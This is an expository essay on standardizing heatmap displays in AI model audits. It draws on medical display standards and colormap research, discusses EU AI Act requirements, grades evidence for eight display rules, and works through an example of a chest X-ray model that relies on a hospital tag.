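### Monitors, corneas and rainbow maps

Monitors differ in how they turn a pixel's number into light, so the same X-ray can look completely different on two screens. DICOM's *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2024), part of the main standard for digital medical images, addresses this problem. It specifies how much light each number should produce, using a model of human vision so that equal steps in the numbers look like roughly equal steps in brightness. Suppose a bright monitor can show 600 distinguishable greys and a dim one only 400. A pixel halfway up the range gets about the 300th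 grey on the first and the 200th on the second, so it looks mid-grey on both, although the dim monitor still shows less detail.

According to DICOM, a better function than its own may exist, but almost any single function would be a great improvement on a network with many kinds of screen.

This standard has a measured benefit. In *The influence of a perceptually linearized display on observer performance*, Krupinski and Roehrig (2000) had six radiologists search 50 pairs of mammograms on a monitor with perceptually even steps and on one without. With even steps, the radiologists detected masses and calcium specks significantly better (*p* = 0.003) and spent less time on areas they correctly judged to be clear. For colour, the consensus report *Consistency and Standardization of Color in Medical Imaging* found no strong clinical evidence that calibration improves diagnosis, though some studies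 found that it saves time.

Someone also needs to check that a standard is followed. After New York City introduced quality rules for diagnostic monitors in 2016, Ruuge, Mahmood and Erdi (2017), in *The assessment and characterization of the built‐in internal photometer*, tested 79 of them. Two failed the greyscale calibration when measured with their built-in light meters, but 15 failed when measured with an external meter. An auditor who relies on a developer's description of its own drawing settings may similarly miss violations that an independent check would find.

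Corneal maps resemble heatmaps. They show how strongly each part of the eye's surface bends light, and help doctors decide who can safely have laser surgery. Contact Lens Spectrum's *Topography Topics* describes a "normalized" scale that fits the colours to each eye's range, so very different corneas can look equally curved. Per-image normalization of heatmaps causes the same problem.

A fixed color scale solves this problem, but someone has to choose its range. *Standardized Color-coded Maps for Corneal Topography* (1993) compared scales with steps of 1.0 and 1.5 dioptres on 252 corneas. Both showed every relevant feature of corneas within their range. When a cornea had values outside the narrower scale, its steepest or flattest areas looked falsely smooth, as clipped scores do in a heatmap. In *The Universal Standard Scale*, Smolek, Klyce and Hovis (2002) criticised the American standard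 of the time partly because it showed abnormal patterns in green, which users associate with a normal eye. They proposed a scale from 30 to 67.5 dioptres, which covered more than 99.9% of the values in 388 maps. The current guidance in DICOM's *Explanatory Information* (2026) also uses fixed steps and reserves green for normal values.

Neither of these comparisons measured whether doctors made better decisions. *Variability of Subjective Classifications of Corneal Topography Maps From LASIK Candidates* (2013) came closer by having eleven specialists rate 25 eyes for the risk of ectasia, a bulging of the cornea after surgery, first using an absolute scale and three months later using a normative one. A specialist's two ratings of the same eye matched in only 121 of 275 cases (44%), and eight of the eleven specialists gave significantly higher ratings the second time. But the specialists agreed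 with one another hardly any more with the normative scale, matching the most common rating in 61% of cases, compared with 60% before.

Some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody rated the eyes twice on the same scale. But inconsistency alone would not move eight people's ratings in the same direction. A new scale can apparently change experts' ratings without making the experts agree more. Higher ratings are also not necessarily more accurate, because only 11 of the 25 eyes had developed ectasia.

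Measuring the shape directly can avoid the problem. In *Clinical Validation of the Automated Characterization of Cone Size and Center* (2021), clinicians' estimates of the size of a corneal bulge varied by up to 55% and depended heavily on the type of map. An automatic measurement stayed within the range of their estimates and didn't depend on the map or its colours.

The best-known reform in science more broadly is the campaign against rainbow colormaps. In *The misuse of colour in science communication*, Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020) called on researchers, publishers and the press to replace them with perceptually uniform ones. They calculated that the rainbow colormap jet distorts data by more than 7% of the displayed range. To do this, they added up the perceived colour differences along the scale and compared the running total with the data. For example, if the lowest 40% of the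 values take up 47% of the total colour change, the error at that point is 7 percentage points. This is a property of the colormap, and they did not test whether readers made errors of that size.

Advice alone seems to achieve little. Stoelzle and Stein (2021), in *Rainbow color map distorts and misleads research in hydrology*, checked 263 papers that one journal published in 2020. The journal's guidelines asked authors not to use red and green side by side, but 47% of the papers had a rainbow colormap or a problem with red and green. Reviewers asked for improvements to colour or readability in only nine cases. Rainbow colormaps were about as common in the published papers (24%) as in a sample of preprints (25%), so peer review had not removed them. Nearly all these papers came out before the appeal by Crameri and colleagues, so they can't show whether it worked.

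Changing the default settings reaches people who never read guidelines. *How rainbow colour maps can distort data and be misleading* (2021) reports that MATLAB and Python had dropped the rainbow as their default. But the code in the official Keras example for Grad-CAM specifies jet, a rainbow colour map, so anyone who copies it gets a rainbow whatever the default is.

### What the EU AI Act requires

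The EU AI Act's *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to enable the people who oversee these systems to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools, and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

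Neither article prescribes a colour scale, a legend or any other display format. Both concern people who oversee a system in use, so they don't directly govern the figures in an audit before release. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explanation techniques among practices that can help providers comply with Article 13. A provider could include heatmaps in its compliance file, and the articles don't specifically forbid normalizing each heatmap separately or leaving out the legend. A heatmap that regularly misled users would be hard to reconcile with the duty to enable correct interpretation, but the articles contain no test for this.

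The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. For now, anyone who wants display rules for an audit has to write them into the audit's terms.

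### How to grade the evidence

In addition to their experiment on spinal fractures, Famiglini and colleagues proposed a ranking of evidence for design choices in AI, modelled on evidence-based medicine. In shortened form it looks like this:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review or meta-analysis of experiments with practitioners |
| 2 | Randomized experiment with practitioners, new cases, real workplace |
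| 3 | As level 2, but not randomized |
| 4 | Randomized experiment with practitioners, past cases, laboratory |
| 5 | As level 4, but not randomized, or with simulated cases |
| 6 | Non-randomized experiment with laypeople, simulated cases |
| 7 | Test of a model on data from several sources, without users |
| 8 | Test of a model on data from one source, without users |
| 9 | Consensus of an authoritative body |
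| 10 | Expert opinion or case study |

Famiglini and colleagues acknowledge that any such ranking is partly arbitrary. This one has gaps that matter for audits. It has no level for randomized experiments with laypeople, which supply much of the evidence on heatmaps, though level 6 is the closest fit. The ranking also has no level for claims that arithmetic alone can establish, such as that two maps whose scores differ by a factor of 40 look identical after min-max normalization.

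The levels also don't account for study size. Famiglini and colleagues placed their own result on colour schemes, which came from only 16 physicians, at levels 4 and 5, well above the expert opinion it contradicted. The experiments with 818 people on a biased loan model would rank lower.

Finally, "practitioner" in an audit has to mean someone who examines models professionally, because the task is to judge a model. A radiologist would be a practitioner if the task were to find a fracture.

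### Eight rules and what they cost

| Rule | Best level |
|---|---|
| Use a shared scale with a printed legend | 5 |
| Make lightness rise steadily with the score | 6 |
| Show the untouched input beside the overlay | 10 |
| Record every processing setting | 6 |
| Add a control map from a randomized model | 8 |
| Put numbers or bars beside coloured words | 6 |
| Show random and weak examples beside the strongest | 6 |
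| Test auditors on models with known faults | 4 |

For most rules, the level describes the evidence that the problem exists. Researchers have tested the remedy only for colour scales, for bars and exact values, and to some extent for panels of examples.

**Images should share one scale and have a printed legend.** The evidence that a scale can change professional verdicts comes from the corneal specialists, not from work on neural networks, and it doesn't show which scale is best. The case for using one scale across images is mainly arithmetic, since separate scales hide differences in strength. The legend should give the original scores and explain their unit, because about half of the practitioners surveyed by Kaur and colleagues could not explain an axis labelled "Score".

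On a shared scale, faint maps look blank. Eye doctors have the same problem, and Contact Lens Spectrum notes that a normalized scale, which is fitted to a single eye, gives very detailed information about that eye. An audit can print a second copy of a faint map on its own scale, labeled as not comparable with other maps.

**Lightness should rise steadily with the score.** In the artery experiment, medical students missed far more low-stress regions with a rainbow scale than with a diverging one. But the diverging scale ran from red through white to black, so its lightness rose and then fell. The result is therefore evidence against the rainbow in a search task, but it supports steadily rising lightness only indirectly. More generally, Crameri and colleagues point out that a scale whose lightness changes steadily stays readable in black-and-white print and for people with colour-vision deficiency.

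Signed scores are an exception because they need a diverging colormap, with lightness that changes steadily on each side of zero. The main objection to requiring steady changes in lightness is that people in Reda and Szafir's experiments compared whole patterns slightly better with rainbow colormaps. Auditors who need to compare whole patterns can switch to a second colormap, as long as the record also includes the one whose lightness changes steadily.

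**The untouched input should appear beside the overlay.** An overlay mixes the photograph's lightness with the heatmap's, so identical scores can differ by almost 40 points in lightness. The untouched photograph shows the auditor which edges and bright patches were already there. The only evidence from users is level 10, the opinion of radiologists who wanted to switch the heatmap off. Showing both pictures takes twice the space, and the auditor has to match locations by eye. On a screen, a cursor that moves over both at once would make the matching easier.

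**An audit should record every processing setting.** Zhao and colleagues found that people judged the same map to fit an object at some thresholds but not at others. The record should include the attribution method, its layer or baseline, the random seed, the class being explained, how positive and negative values are handled, the range, clipping, enlargement, colormap, opacity and any threshold. It should also state how the developer chose the examples.

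Few people will read such a list, and even a complete one doesn't stop a developer from trying twenty thresholds and reporting the most flattering result. The developer should therefore fix the settings before looking at the maps and give the auditor the raw scores, so the auditor can redraw a few figures independently.

**An audit should show a control map from a randomized model.** The 2018 randomization tests, which involved no users (level 8), showed that some methods produce nearly the same picture whether or not the network has learned anything. The control should replace all the weights, because Binder and colleagues showed that a faithful map may rightly stay similar when some trained layers remain. Running the control takes little computing time, but an outside auditor without access to the weights has to ask the developer to do it.

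Showing a random network's map as a control conflicts with using a shared scale. The random network's scores may be so small that its map looks blank on the trained network's scale, even if both maps have the same pattern. The control therefore needs its own scale, with the sum of its scores printed underneath.

**Coloured words should have numbers or bars beside them.** Bars removed the effect of word length on lay readers, and exact values made charts of the loan model much easier to understand. Both results are at level 6. Bars did not stop people from comparing each word with its neighbours, and the five medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study found them less helpful than shading. Keeping the shading and adding a number to the highest-scoring words is a reasonable compromise, though nobody has tested it.

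**Panels should show random and weak examples beside the strongest.** People who had learned about a unit from the images that activate it most strongly did much worse at predicting its response to slightly less extreme ones. No one has tested whether showing examples from the whole range would fix this. These examples would make a panel longer and messier, and they might lead an auditor to reject a label that describes the feature's strong activations well. Printing the share of examples that fit the label in each interval of activation strength would help prevent such rejections.

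For heatmaps, the same rule means drawing images at random. If a fault affects a share *f* of the images, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* random images is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

An auditor needs to view 29 heatmaps for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 10% of the images, and 299 for one that affects 1%. These figures assume that the auditor recognises the fault on sight. Rarer faults therefore quickly become impractical to find by looking.

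**Auditors should be tested on models with known faults.** This rule has the highest grade because of the randomized experiment by Kaur and colleagues, in which practitioners with ready-made charts gave fewer right answers than those who wrote code. The practitioners' confidence would not have revealed the difference. The experiment shows why testing is necessary, but it does not show that tested auditors do better work afterwards.

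Testing is also the rule that takes the most resources to follow. Someone has to build faulty models, along with sound ones to measure false alarms. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Small tests give imprecise results. For a hit rate of 14 out of 20 (70%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Researchers would need about 120 judgments of faulty models with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new display raises the hit rate from 70% to 85%. One organisation would struggle to do this for every audit, but several could share a collection of test models if they kept it secret from developers.

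### The case against a fixed standard

The best display depends on the task, and a standard could force everyone to use a display that suits only some of them. In the 2026 study of document questions, people preferred a box for marking an answer but a heatmap for showing relevant areas. In their review of research on presenting explanations, *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) reject a single design for everyone, because users differ and each user's needs can change.

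DICOM's *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2026) specifies only how monitors convert pixel values to light. Before that conversion, a radiologist can still select part of the range of pixel values to see bone or soft tissue more clearly. An audit standard could likewise require one baseline figure and the raw scores, and let auditors add any view they find useful. They could then compare models using the same type of figure without having to rely on it alone.

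A more serious worry is that a uniform format could make weak methods look more reliable than they are. Kaur and colleagues observed that some data scientists trusted tools because they were popular and freely available. An official layout with a legend, a list of settings and a reference number could inspire the same trust, even in an attribution method that marks the edges of a photograph regardless of what the network has learned. Developers might also adjust their models or methods until the required figure looked good.

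Rules about colour and scale would not prevent this, since they make a picture accurate about the scores and not about the model. The control map and the tests of auditors differ because a method can fail them. A standard should therefore let an audit report that no heatmap passed and leave the figure out. Requiring a heatmap from every audit would probably do more harm than good.

A standard also has to define compliance. DICOM does not do this for its greyscale function, because a definition would require thorough studies of how sensitive people are to deviations. Audits can at least use conditions that anyone can check, such as whether the legend gives original scores and whether a second person can reproduce the figure from the record. Judging whether a control map is "too similar" is harder, because random noise scores nearly perfectly on the similarity index SSIM. Until there is a better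 measure, auditors will have to compare both maps by eye and explain their judgment in writing.

### One figure before and after

Suppose a developer submits a network that screens chest X-rays and flags any patient whose predicted probability of pneumonia is above 10%. The report shows two flagged X-rays under the caption "The model focuses on the diseased lung". Each has an overlay in the jet colormap, with a bright red patch on the lung. The report has no legend and doesn't explain how the developer chose the images.

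The auditor asks for the raw scores, which come from Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. The developer added them up by region. The network gives a probability of 5% for the black image, 95% for patient A's image and 14% for patient B's, so the scores sum to 0.90 for A and 0.09 for B.

| Region | Score, A | Score, B | Colour strength, own scale (A and B) | Colour strength, shared scale (A) | Colour strength, shared scale (B) |
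|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased lung | 0.55 | 0.055 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Hospital tag | 0.25 | 0.025 | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 0.010 | 18% | 18% | 2% |

A developer mapped a network's evidence for pneumonia in images from two patients, scaled each map to its own maximum, and hid everything below half of that maximum. As a result, the two maps looked the same, although their scores differed by a factor of ten. The cutoff also hid the hospital tag in the corner of both images, which scored just below it but supplied more than a quarter of the evidence for pneumonia.

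The new figure shows each X-ray without colour, with its map beside it on a scale from white to dark blue. The legend runs from 0 to 0.55 and labels the scores as changes in the predicted probability. The tag is now plainly visible for patient A. Patient B's map is almost blank, so the auditor adds a second, labelled copy on its own scale. The settings fit in four lines below the figure.

The auditor also draws 29 flagged X-rays at random. The tag scores higher than the lung in eight of them, which the two chosen examples gave no reason to expect.

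The auditor then draws a control map from the same network with random weights. Its scores sum to only 0.004, so it needs its own scale. On that scale, the tag is the strongest region and the lung is 30% as strong. Integrated Gradients scales each pixel's score by its distance from black, so white letters can score highly whatever the weights are. The highlight on the lung therefore depends on what the network learned, but the one on the tag might not.

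More visualizations cannot settle the auditor's suspicion that the network relies on the tag. To test it, the auditor pastes the tag into the corner of 200 X-rays that have no tag and that the network did not flag. The network now flags 50 of them. When the auditor instead pastes in a plain white rectangle of the same size, the network flags four. The network therefore relies on the tag, and the audit can report this with the two counts and no heatmap.
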